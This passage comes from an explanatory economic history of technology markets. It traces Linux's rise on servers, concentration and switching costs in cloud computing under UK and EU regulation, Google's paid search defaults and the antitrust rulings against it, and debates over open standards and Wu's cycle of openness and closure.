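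Linux made little difference to most PC users. Windows was already on the computers they bought, and its price was a small part of the total, so a free system saved them little. To switch, they would have had to learn a new system and replace many of their programs. Jackson recognised that volunteers might write free programs for Linux without expecting large sales, but he doubted that enough would do so to produce and maintain the range of software that PC users wanted.

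Linux faced a much lower barrier on servers, the computers that supply web pages and data to other machines. A server may need only a few programs, such as a database and a program that sends out web pages, and free versions of both existed by the late 1990s. Many companies wrote the rest of their server software themselves. Linux also resembles Unix, an older family of operating systems common on servers, so developers could port Unix programs easily. Visitors to a website do not need the same operating system as the server, because their computers communicate with it through open web standards.

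Companies with many servers also had more to gain from a free system. If a licence costs $100, a PC user who switches to Linux saves $100 but has to do all the work of switching. A company with 10,000 servers saves $1 million, and a few engineers can switch every server.

Linux now runs most web servers, and since 2017 it has run all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Cloud companies also use it for much of the computing power they rent out. On desktops and laptops, by contrast, counts of website visits in 2025 put Windows at about 70% worldwide, Apple's system at about 15% and Linux at about 4%, with much of the rest unidentified. These figures measure use, so they are not directly comparable with the market shares in the Microsoft case.

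The applications barrier on desktops is lower than it was in 1999. People can now use email, word processors and many business programs through a browser on any operating system. Copying the functions of Windows, which Jackson thought virtually impossible, has also become practical for some uses. Since 2018, the games company Valve has offered software that lets thousands of Windows games run on Linux. Linux's share of desktop use has roughly doubled from about 2% in 2020, but most new PCs still come with Windows installed.

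## Cloud computing and the cost of leaving

Cloud computing means renting computing power and storage over a network instead of owning the machines. Amazon opened the modern market in 2006 with Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud followed. Much of what they rent out runs on Linux, so no company controls this market through the operating system in the way Microsoft controlled the PC market. These three companies nevertheless receive about three-fifths of the market's revenue. Few firms can afford to build data centres on the same scale, and established customers find it expensive to switch providers.

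### Parts that anyone can obtain

Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and several Taiwanese manufacturers sell standard servers to anyone. Since 2011 the Open Compute Project, which Facebook started, has published designs for data-centre hardware that any manufacturer may use.

The basic software is just as easy to get. A *virtual machine* is a program that behaves like a separate computer, so one server can hold the work of many customers. Linux has included software for running virtual machines since 2007, and both Amazon and Google build on that software. A *container* packages a program with the files it needs, so it runs the same way on different servers. Google released Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers, as open-source software in 2014. Anyone may use and change open-source code, and all three leaders now sell a version of Kubernetes. PostgreSQL and MySQL are open-source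 databases. OpenStack, which NASA and the hosting company Rackspace began in 2010, joins such parts into a working cloud.

A competent company can therefore build a small cloud without a rival's permission, and many have. Hetzner in Germany and OVHcloud in France often rent out servers for much less than AWS. Some customers have gone back to owning servers. The American software company 37signals spent $3.2 million on cloud services in 2022, then bought about $700,000 worth of Dell servers and moved its applications onto them. By 2024 it expected to save more than $10 million over five years. It had written its own applications and employed engineers who knew how to run servers, which made leaving easier than it would be for most firms.

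### Who sells it

The most widely quoted market shares come from Synergy Research Group, which measures worldwide enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure services. This market includes rented computing and storage, and databases and programming tools that the provider runs for the customer, but not finished applications such as email. Spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

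| Provider | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The leaders' combined share has hardly changed. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. The 2026 figures add up to 61%.

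Europe's cloud market is more concentrated, according to *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the final decision in an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In 2024, Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of infrastructure services (raw processing, storage and networking) in the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5% to 10%. In platform services, which customers use to build and run applications, Microsoft had 20% to 30%, Amazon 10% to 20% and Google 5% to 10%.

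### What it costs to leave

The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. More customers use several providers at once (multi-homing, or "multi-cloud" in this industry), but they are mostly large customers, and even they usually spend most of their money with one provider.

Cloud providers normally charge customers to move data out but not to move it in. In the United States, AWS's standard charge for sending data to the Internet has long started at 9 cents a gigabyte and fallen with volume, so sending 100 terabytes in a month costs about $8,000. These *egress fees* matter most to customers who store a lot of data relative to what they spend on computing. All three leading providers began waiving the fees for departing customers in early 2024, but a company that wanted to keep its data in one cloud and analyse it in another still had to pay them every month.

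The choice of database matters more. A company that rents a standard PostgreSQL database can export the contents and load them into PostgreSQL elsewhere. But Amazon also sells DynamoDB, a database of its own design, and programs written for it use commands that other databases do not support. Each leading provider sells many such *proprietary managed services*. They spare customers the work of installing and repairing software, but a customer who leaves has to rewrite every program that depends on them. Each cloud also has its own system for controlling what people and programs can access, and a customer who leaves must rebuild those permissions.

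Large customers often promise to spend a certain amount in return for a discount. Suppose a company commits to services with a list price of $1 million a year and gets 10% off, so it pays $900,000. If it moved a quarter of the work to a rival, it would lose the whole discount and pay $750,000 for the rest. To save the company money, the rival would have to charge less than $150,000 for work with a list price of $250,000, a cut of more than 40%. Discounts that shrink gradually as spending falls would be easier for rivals to compete with.

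Microsoft's software can also make a rival cloud more expensive. Many companies depend on Windows Server or on SQL Server, Microsoft's database, and customers can rent both on AWS or Google Cloud. The CMA found that the wholesale price Microsoft charges Amazon and Google for some of its products can be higher than the retail price it charges some Azure customers. If the software costs an Azure customer $80 and Amazon $100, Amazon must charge at least $20 less than Microsoft for the computing to match the total price. In most cases, customers also cannot transfer licences they already own to Amazon or Google. Microsoft's strength in operating systems therefore helps it in the cloud, even though Linux is freely available there.

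Finally, engineers learn one provider's tools, and much of that knowledge is useless with another's. Retraining them costs money, and they make more mistakes while they learn. A firm may also struggle to judge whether moving is worth the expense, because the people who understand its present system know little about the alternative.

### A customer who stays

For example, a company might pay $900,000 a year for cloud computing, after a 10% discount on the list price of $1 million. A rival offers the same computing for $800,000 a year. To switch, the company would have to rewrite the programs that use its provider's own database, retrain its staff and copy out 500 terabytes of data. It would weigh the costs of moving against the savings over three years.

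| | Gain or loss over three years |
|---|---|
| The rival's list price is 20% lower | +$600,000 |
| The company gives up its 10% discount | −$300,000 |
| Two engineers spend a year rewriting programs, at $150,000 each | −$300,000 |
| Staff retraining | −$50,000 |
| Copying out the data at 6 cents a gigabyte | −$30,000 |
| Total | −$80,000 |

The company stays, although the rival's computing is a fifth cheaper. It would still lose $50,000 by moving if data transfer were free, but it would gain $70,000 if rewriting its software cost half as much. AI coding agents could make such a move worthwhile by lowering the cost of rewriting.

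A rival could also win the company's business by matching the 10% discount, which would save the company another $240,000 over the three years. Other providers can profitably compete against committed-spend discounts, which helps explain why the CMA concluded that these discounts, in their current form, do not harm competition.

The one-off costs of the move come to $380,000, or about $127,000 a year. The current provider can therefore charge about that much more a year than its rival before the company would save money by leaving. But the provider may have to give up some of this money in advance to win the customer, because rivals also want customers who will find it hard to leave. All three leading providers offer free credits to attract start-ups. The CMA saw a risk to smaller providers that cannot afford to match the credits, but did not think the credits were harming competition yet.

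### Scale or switching costs?

The largest providers would have an advantage even if customers could leave for free. They have lower average costs than small ones, and a newcomer must pay for data centres and networks that it could not easily sell if it failed. Pooling also helps, because customers who are busy at different times can share servers, much as Insull's customers shared generators. Software has the most extreme economies of scale. If a managed database costs $50 million a year to develop, the annual development cost per customer is $50,000 with 1,000 customers and $500 with 100,000.

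Economies of scale limit how many firms can offer a broad and cheap cloud, while switching costs limit how readily customers move between providers. The CMA's market shares allow a rough comparison of the two. Proprietary interfaces are mostly found in platform services, while data centres are the main expense in infrastructure. If switching costs were the chief cause of concentration, platform services should be more concentrated than infrastructure. Infrastructure is in fact more concentrated, which suggests that scale matters more. This test is imperfect because a customer who adopts Amazon's database will usually rent Amazon's servers too.

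The firms that recently reached Synergy's top ranks, such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, had the money to fill large data centres. Smaller hosts offer much the same open software but have not grown large.

Customers pass up the lower prices that some of those hosts offer for reasons other than scale. Some want the leaders' wide range of services, and others would lose more by moving than they would save. The CMA also found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns on their cloud businesses substantially above their cost of capital, which is unusual among owners of infrastructure. If customers could leave easily, even two or three large firms would have to pass on more of their savings. Scale therefore better explains why there are so few large providers, while switching costs better explain the prices they can charge existing customers.

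Open components can lower switching costs, though they do not make data centres cheaper for small firms than for large ones. A customer that uses only PostgreSQL, Linux and standard containers can move with relatively little rewriting. But it must do without convenient services or run substitutes itself, and many customers think this is not worthwhile.

### Open code and the firm that hosts it

Open-source software can even help a cloud provider compete with the company that wrote it. Elasticsearch, which lets programs search large collections of text and records, appeared in 2010 under a licence that allowed anyone to sell it. Its developers founded a company, Elastic, which earned money from support and extra features. In 2015 Amazon began selling Elasticsearch as a managed service on AWS.

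Amazon had two advantages. Its customers could add the service to the account where they already kept data, and Amazon did not have to pay for most of the programming. If running the service costs $70 a month per customer and developing it costs another $20, the developer must charge $90 to cover both, while a host that takes the code for free can charge less.

Elastic sued Amazon in 2019 over its use of the Elasticsearch name, and in January 2021 announced two stricter licences for new versions of the software. One barred other firms from selling it as a managed service. The other allowed this only if the seller published the code for the whole system behind the service. Amazon responded by copying the last version under the old licence and developing it separately as OpenSearch. Amazon's customers could continue with little disruption. The two companies settled the trademark case in 2022.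 Amazon handed OpenSearch to the non-profit Linux Foundation in 2024, the same year Elastic restored an open-source licence as an option.

Redis, a database that keeps data in memory for speed, followed a similar course. Its owner restricted the licence in March 2024. Within days, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others backed a free copy called Valkey. Amazon later priced its Valkey service 20% to 33% below its Redis service.

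In both cases, users gained from the right to copy because it stopped the software's owner from dictating terms. Elastic also survived, and its revenue more than doubled between its 2021 and 2025 financial years, to nearly $1.5 billion. But Elastic's own managed service runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so Elastic pays its competitors for hosting. For this reason, the CMA considers independent software firms a limited check on infrastructure providers. In the five-layer example, open licences brought competition to the software layer, which let the owners of another layer sell more.

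### The UK inquiry

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, referred the cloud market to the CMA in October 2023. Amazon and Microsoft opposed the referral, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*. In its final decision on 31 July 2025, the CMA concluded that competition was not working well because the market was concentrated and hard to enter, technical and commercial barriers locked customers into their first choice, and Microsoft's licensing weakened Amazon and Google. Customers used some Microsoft products far more on Azure than on rival clouds, and the gap was so large that the CMA thought licensing must have contributed to it.

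The CMA noted, as an illustration, that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year, out of the £10.5 billion they spent in 2024. It did not estimate how much customers were actually overpaying.

Amazon called the decision unwarranted and said it disregarded clear evidence of strong competition. Microsoft replied that AI and record investment had made the market more dynamic than ever, and complained that the recommendations left out Google, one of the fastest-growing providers. Amazon had itself complained to the CMA about Microsoft's licences. Google's growth is fair evidence that the market is not static, but it is a weaker defence of the licensing terms, because Google is one of the firms that pays Microsoft under those terms.

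The group that ran the inquiry proposed no remedies of its own, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. It instead recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the authority write binding rules for each firm.

The board took a softer approach to cloud services in March 2026. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what Microsoft and Amazon had done or promised. Both would write free data transfer for departing UK customers into their contracts, allow 180 days for the move (up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon), and extend the offer to customers moving only one service. They would charge customers using several clouds at once no more than cost for data transfers, and would connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The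 board welcomed these steps but said their effect was not yet clear. It wanted further measures to help customers manage applications across clouds, and planned to review progress after six months.

These promises mainly address the smallest item in the worked example. The CMA expected AI coding agents to reduce the effort of switching at least somewhat, but any such reduction depends more on the technology than on the promises.

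The board saw no material progress on licensing and decided to investigate Microsoft's business software as a whole. Adshead (2026) reported in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* that, by June, 25 organisations had supported strategic market status for that software. One of them, the Open Cloud Coalition, put the cost to the public sector at £60 million a year, but it is an interested party because Google is a member. The CMA proposed granting the status in its *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, and the final decision is due by 13 February 2027. The CMA may then take up cloud licensing, among other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Microsoft is under no order to change its licences, nearly a year and a half after the CMA found that they were harming competition.

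### European rules

The European Union passed a law on leaving cloud providers before it investigated the cloud market. The main rules of its Data Act, which have applied since September 2025, give every cloud customer a right to leave. A provider may require at most two months' notice. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027, it may charge departing customers no more than the transfer costs it, and from that date it may not charge them for switching. It may still charge customers who use two clouds side by side, but only at cost.

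The Act also deals with technical barriers. Sellers of raw computing must take reasonable steps to help a departing customer get comparable results from the new provider. Sellers of other services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. But a provider does not have to reveal trade secrets or rebuild its service on a rival's system, so the customer still has to rewrite programs that rely on the old service. The ban on switching charges also does not cover penalties for ending a contract early, so a customer who has promised three years of spending may have to pay for leaving after one.

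Providers have changed their terms in response. In September 2025, Microsoft capped charges for transfers between clouds at cost in both the UK and the EU, and AWS has published the data formats of more than 200 services. The rules also seem to have led some smaller providers to reduce charges where competition had not. IBM told the CMA that it would charge EU customers at cost and then nothing, in line with the Act, but would not offer the at-cost rate in the UK, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*.

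The EU's other instrument is the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers, and opened a third inquiry into whether the Act's duties suit cloud services.

On 25 June 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026). Neither service meets the Act's numerical thresholds. According to TMTPost's Chinese-language report *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, the Commission relied on their long-standing lead, their large customer base and the high cost of switching. It also said that AI tools and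 partnerships, including the cloud firms' stakes in AI developers, had become decisive when businesses choose a cloud.

A final decision has taken longer than expected. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report of a draft that would name both services in November. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the designation was coming, but the Commission had not confirmed it. Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply, so the new duties could hardly take effect before the middle of 2027.

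### How much the leaders still compete

The three leaders take business from one another. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Amazon lost three points of market share and Google gained three, while Google's cloud revenue rose by 103%. The whole market doubled in eight quarters, so about half of today's spending is new since 2024, and providers had to compete for at least part of it. Switching costs protect a provider less in such a market than in one where most customers chose their provider years ago.

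Customers have benefited from this rivalry. They told the CMA that the providers offer good quality and innovation. Some prices have risen in recent years and others have fallen, and Amazon says it has cut prices more than 100 times since 2006. Providers have even competed on egress fees. When the Data Act required them to offer transfers between clouds at cost, Google made these transfers free for customers in the EU and the UK.

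The gains from competition for new work may not reach existing customers. Providers negotiate large cloud contracts individually, so they can offer a low price to a customer who is still choosing and a higher one to a customer who would find it expensive to leave. The high returns that the CMA found at Microsoft and AWS are hard to explain if competition for new work protected everyone.

New entrants are a stronger sign of change, but most of them sell computing for AI. SpaceX had 3% of Synergy's market in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic and CoreWeave had 2% each. In 2025, the CMA found that the specialised computing used for AI was no substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure and had few customers, mainly AI developers. A retailer moving its stock database gains little from a new supplier of AI computing. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers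 would struggle to make a profit, and he expects some to merge or sell.

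## The commercial web and the pull of defaults and data

Switching search engines is much easier than leaving a cloud provider, which can take a company months of work. Anyone can type in another search engine's address, yet Google's share of US searches rose from about 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020. Google built this position on the web, whose basic standards no company owns. It supplied search, which the web's designers had left out, and then kept its lead with the help of data from its users and payments to be the default search engine.

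### What the web's designers left out

Tim Berners-Lee created the web around 1990 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, which gave up its rights to the software in 1993. The HTTP standard sets out how a browser requests a page from another computer, and the HTML standard sets out how the page marks its text, pictures and links. Anyone may write a browser, publish a page or link to someone else's page without asking permission.

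Web links point in one direction, and nobody keeps a register of pages. Publishers therefore did not have to coordinate, which helped the web grow quickly, but readers had no way to find a page whose address they did not know. The web's standards also gave sites no way to check who a visitor was, take a payment or sell advertising space.

| Function | What the early standards offered | Who filled the gap |
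|---|---|---|
| Finding pages | Addresses and links | Search engines, above all Google |
| Identity | No way to recognise a person across sites | Google, Apple and Facebook, through their login buttons |
| Payment | A reserved code meaning "payment required" | Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe |
| Selling advertising | Space on a page | Advertising exchanges, the largest of them Google's |

Open standards for some of these functions came later, but control stayed concentrated. OpenID Connect, for example, lets a site accept a login from any organisation that follows the standard. Each extra login button takes up space and needs upkeep, so most sites show only the ones that many visitors already use. A new login provider attracts few users because few sites accept it, and few sites accept it because it has few users.

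The designers of HTTP never specified how anyone would use the payment code. Shops took bank cards instead, and a shop that refuses Visa and Mastercard turns away many of its customers. Cards also work badly for small payments. If a card payment costs the seller 30 cents plus 3%, a publisher that charges 25 cents for an article loses money on every sale. Many publishers made their pages free and sold advertising, so they came to depend on the firms that could bring them readers and advertisers.

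### From public links to private clicks

A search engine crawls the web by following links and copying the pages it finds. It stores the copies in an index and ranks the relevant ones when someone enters a query. A newcomer can do all this with public material. In 1998, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, ranked pages partly by how many others linked to them, and gave more weight to links from pages that many others linked to. Website owners had made those links for their own purposes, and any rival could have collected them. Google overtook AltaVista and Yahoo within a few years, so at this stage the openness of the web helped a small firm displace larger ones.

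Clicks are a different kind of data because only the search engine can record which result a user chooses and how soon the user comes back to try another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) reports the trial court's findings, in the government's case against Google, that user data help an engine decide which sites to crawl, interpret misspelled queries and rank the results. The brief argues one side of the case, but it quotes the court's findings at length.

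Better search results attract more users, who supply more data. More users also bring in more advertising revenue, which a search company can spend on engineers or new ways to reach users. The court found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data. Microsoft, which owns the search engine Bing, would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much.

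The advantage is greatest for unusual queries. Suppose an engine must receive a query 100 times before it can rank the results well. One engine handles 15 billion queries a month and another handles 1 billion.

| How common the query is | Time for the large engine | Time for the small engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2 days | 1 month |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 7 months | More than 8 years |

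Both engines soon learn to answer common queries, but the small one may never catch up on rare ones. Real engines also learn from similar queries, which narrows the gap. The court found that even a little extra data can noticeably improve a small engine, so a user who switches from Google to a rival helps the rival more than it hurts Google.

### Paying to be the default

A browser or phone uses its default search engine unless the user chooses another. Google paid to be the default, which brought it more queries and kept them from its rivals, adding to a data advantage it would have had anyway.

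In 2002, Apple licensed Google's search engine for its Safari browser without promising exclusivity. In 2005, Google worried that Yahoo might replace it and began sharing its advertising revenue with Apple in return for becoming Safari's only default. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to be free to choose other defaults and still receive a share, but Google refused.

On Android phones, Google used its app store as well as money to promote its search engine. Phone makers needed the Play Store, and Google licensed it for free on condition that they also installed its Chrome browser and put its search box on the home screen. In separate contracts, Google shared revenue with phone makers and mobile carriers that did not install rival search services.

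A rival with a weaker product could hardly outbid Google. Suppose searches on one browser earn Google $100 in advertising, and Google pays the browser's maker $36 to be the default. A rival earns half as much per search, and 40% of users go back to Google when the default changes. The rival then earns $30, so the maker would lose $6 by switching even if the rival handed over all of it. Apple faced a similar choice. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) recounts that Microsoft offered Apple all the advertising revenue from Bing searches on Safari, and Apple still expected to earn less than it did from Google.

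### The ruling of August 2024

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. His main figures for the United States follow.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Google's share of general searches, 2020 | Nearly 90%, and nearly 95% on mobile devices |
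| Bing's share | 6%, and 1.3% on mobile devices |
| Google's share of search text advertising | 88% |
| Google's payments for default placement, 2021 | $26.3 billion, almost four times its other search costs combined |
| Its payments to Apple, 2022 | $20 billion |
| Searches made through the defaults it paid for | About 50% |

Another 20% of searches came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves, which also default to Google.

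A monopoly is not illegal in itself under US law. Mehta ruled against the contracts because they shut rivals out of the best way to reach users and so denied them the data they needed to improve. Google argued that it had won the contracts in fair competition, but Mehta found that there had been little competition for them. Steptoe's *United States v Google summary and potential implications* quotes his observation that no other firm had held a default on an Apple or Android device for at least a decade.

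The contracts also discouraged investment. Neeva, a search company founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries without outside help, but it shut down within four years because it could not reach enough users. Apple had the means to build a search engine, but Google's payments gave it a reason not to. Without serious rivals, Google could raise its advertising prices, often by 5% to 15% at a time.

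Google disputes the boundaries of the market. Only about a fifth of its queries are commercial, and those bring in the revenue. Someone shopping for a blender can search on Amazon, and someone planning a trip can use Expedia. These sites probably limit what Google can charge for some advertisements, much as a partial substitute limited the price of the fifth layer in the earlier example. But they cannot replace a service that answers questions on every subject, which is why Mehta left them out of the market.

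### Quality or defaults?

Sceptics think Google's share of searches is due to its quality. Windows computers come with Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Bing by default, but Google still has 80% of searches on Windows. Geoffrey Manne, cited in Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly*, argues from this that a default does little for a poor product. Similarly, after Mozilla made Yahoo the default in its Firefox browser in 2014, many users switched back to Google, and Mozilla later restored Google as the default.

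Yet Bing handles about 80% of searches made in Edge. Both figures can be true because Windows users who care about their search engine tend to download Chrome, while those who stay with Edge mostly accept its default. Neither figure shows what a typical user would do, since users sort themselves this way.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, avoided this problem with a field experiment on more than 2,000 desktop users. Asking Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. But when the researchers paid users to try Bing for two weeks, about a third chose to keep it, and when they changed users' default to Bing, many never changed it back. Many people therefore prefer Google partly because they have not tried anything else. The researchers also estimated that giving Google's data to Bing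 would increase Bing's share only modestly, which casts some doubt on the importance of the data loop, at least for a rival already as large as Bing.

Google stresses that it had 80% of searches by 2009, before the conduct at issue in the case. That is good evidence that it first won through quality, although by then it had been paying Apple for exclusivity for four years. Mehta accepted that the contracts were not the only reason Google kept its monopoly. The contracts probably did more to keep rivals from catching up than to create Google's lead.

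### The remedies and the hope placed in generative AI

The government asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome and stop paying for search defaults. He refused both requests in his remedies opinion of September 2025. He thought the link between the contracts and the monopoly was too weak to justify a forced sale. He accepted that banning the payments could stimulate competition, but feared it would hurt the firms that receive them and, in turn, people who buy phones and use browsers. Mozilla, one of those firms, gets most of its revenue from Google and makes one of the few browsers that do not rely on Google's or Apple's software to display pages.

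Google may pay to be the default but may not demand exclusivity. Browser and phone makers must be free to change the default every year and to set a different one for certain uses, such as private browsing. Google must also give qualified competitors a single copy of certain data from its search index and some of its data on what users search for and click.

Google must also supply these competitors with search results and text advertisements for five years, which lets a new search engine offer good answers while it builds its own index. The new engine may use Google's results for no more than 40% of its queries in the first year, and the limit falls after that, so that it cannot simply resell Google's service.

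The arrival of generative AI (systems such as chatbots that write their own answers) influenced these decisions. People can ask a chatbot many of the questions they used to type into a search engine, and Mehta regarded chatbot companies as a potential threat to Google's dominance. These companies also had more money than existing search rivals to bid for defaults. He was therefore more willing to let the payments continue than he would have been a year earlier. To stop Google from using the same kind of contracts against the newcomers, he applied the limits on exclusivity to Google's AI products. He also let AI companies that planned to compete in search qualify for the shared data.

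AI companies that can afford to bid billions for default placement may well challenge Google, but small ones would still be at a disadvantage. Some of the challengers also need a search engine themselves, because a chatbot has to look up recent facts. An OpenAI executive testified in 2025 that Google had declined to supply OpenAI with search results. Google's new duty to supply competitors could matter more to such a company than the rules on defaults.

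Mehta said he might reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover. The Justice Department objects that a later ban could come too late, because Google can use its profits to fend off AI companies in the meantime.

### The appeals

Google appealed in January 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported that the government and a group of states followed in February. The government no longer seeks the sale of Chrome. It wants the appeals court to find that Mehta should have first asked whether competition could recover without a payment ban, and only then weighed the harm a ban would do to other firms. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported the states' argument that, without a ban, Google can use the profits of its past misconduct to buy new defaults.

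Google largely accepts the facts that Mehta found but says he used the wrong legal test. He asked whether the contracts reasonably appeared capable of helping to preserve the monopoly. According to PPC Land, Google argues that a court should ask this only after finding the conduct unfair on other grounds, because any firm that attracts customers with a better offer helps to preserve its position. The U.S. Department of Justice replies that earlier rulings also use the test to identify unfair conduct, and that Google attached conditions that kept rivals out rather than just making a good offer.

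Google also objects that Mehta never measured how much of its market share came from the contracts, and that generative AI products did not exist when it signed them. Most of the remedies took effect in February 2026 and last for six years, but the two sides are still arguing in the trial court over their scope. Both sides asked for the appeal to be heard as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeals court had not set a date when the government filed its brief in late October.

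### Both sides of the advertising market

When a reader opens a newspaper's web page, a program called an ad server decides which advertisements to show. It can offer the space to an exchange, which collects bids from the tools that advertisers use and picks a winner in a fraction of a second. The ad server, the exchange and the advertisers' tools are separable, and different firms sell each of them, but Google owns leading products in all three categories.

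Google already had many advertisers from its search business when it bought DoubleClick, which owned the leading ad server and a new ad exchange, for $3.1 billion in 2008. It then linked these businesses so that its advertisers bid mainly through its exchange, and publishers could receive the exchange's live bids only if they used its ad server.

This made switching to a rival ad server expensive, even if the rival was free. If Google's advertisers make the best offer for 40% of a newspaper's space, and the next-best offers are a quarter lower, the newspaper loses 10% of its advertising revenue by switching. If its current ad server costs 3% of that revenue, getting a new one for free does not make up the loss.

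In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges and had unlawfully tied the two together. She rejected the government's claim about a third market for the tools that advertisers use. In September, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology.

Brinkema declined to break up the business in September 2026. Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports that she instead ordered a long list of changes to limit Google's ability to favour itself over rival providers. Google has appealed. Publishers suing it separately have asked a New York judge not to delay their trial during the appeal, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three recent attempts by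 US agencies to break up large technology companies, all of which failed, and the web has so far had no equivalent of the settlement that split AT&T in 1984.

### Nottingham on the limits of open standards

Nottingham's RFC 9518 uses the web as one of its main examples of why decentralised standards are not enough to disperse control. People first saw the web as a decentralising force. Its potential for concentration became clear only when large sites used network effects to dominate social networking and online marketplaces, and obtained legal protection against rivals that wanted to connect to them.

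He gives several reasons why engineers cannot prevent this by design. Nobody has to adopt a standard, and a large firm may gain by ignoring it. XMPP, a standard for chat, lets users of different services exchange messages, but many of the largest services that adopted it kept their users separate. A centralised service can also add features without negotiating with other operators, and it has more data to learn from.

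Decentralising one function often shifts the concentration to another, such as governance or software development. Cryptocurrencies, for example, spread the recording of payments over many computers, but in many of them a few participants hold much of the money or voting power. Web standards have grown so complex that few organisations can afford to write a complete browser. Even Microsoft gave up its own page-display software and rebuilt Edge on Google's in 2020.

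In *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?*, Nottingham (2023) recalls that he began the work with more hope for standards and lost much of it as he studied how markets and incentives work. His account fits search well, except that concentration in search arose in a new market instead of moving there from another part of the web. The web created a need for search, and one firm came to dominate the market. Openness may therefore create new bottlenecks as well as shift existing ones.

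Standards can still remove particular kinds of control. The technical community promoted encrypted web connections, which largely stopped network operators from reading and altering the pages that passed through their equipment. Nottingham also wants standards to make it easier to change providers. He sees more promise in laws that require large services to work with others, if engineers help write the specifications.

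He does not want to decentralise everything. Internet addresses, like Internet names, need a single authority so that no two networks receive the same ones. Two people who want to start a private chat usually need a third party to help their devices find each other. Risky work such as processing card payments may be safer with a few specialists, and a central operator can enforce rules that a community values, such as limits on abusive posts. In such cases, he wants governance to keep the central party in check. The organisation that oversees Internet names, for example, includes representatives of users, companies and governments, but nobody has set up a similar body for web search.

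### Wu's cycle and its critics

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, sees the web's history as part of a longer pattern. In *The Master Switch* (2010), he argues that American information industries, including telephone, radio and film, tend to start open, with many amateurs and small firms, and then close under a monopoly or cartel. In his account, they stay closed until an invention or the government opens them again.

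The cycle depends partly on how dominant firms treat inventions that might replace them. In the 1930s, an engineer at AT&T's laboratories built an answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. Wu recounts that AT&T suppressed it because managers feared people would use the telephone less if their conversations could be recorded. Wu therefore wants the law to keep the owners of networks separate from the firms that depend on them.

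*The Age of Extraction* (2025) applies the argument to online platforms. Wu says platforms first attracted sellers, writers and software developers by helping them reach customers, then took a growing share of the proceeds once those people had nowhere else to go. He proposes enforcing antitrust law more strongly and giving platforms duties like those of public utilities.

Critics reply that new technology replaces dominant firms before they can close an industry for good, a process the economist Joseph Schumpeter called "creative destruction". Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, argued in a series of 2010 reviews that Wu underestimated this process and that governments had created or protected many of the monopolies in his book. AT&T's history partly supports his point about governments, since regulators approved nearly all of its purchases after 1921. On the web, Google displaced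 AltaVista, and Facebook displaced MySpace. In November 2025, a federal judge rejected the government's claim that Facebook's owner, Meta, had a monopoly in social networking, largely because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users.

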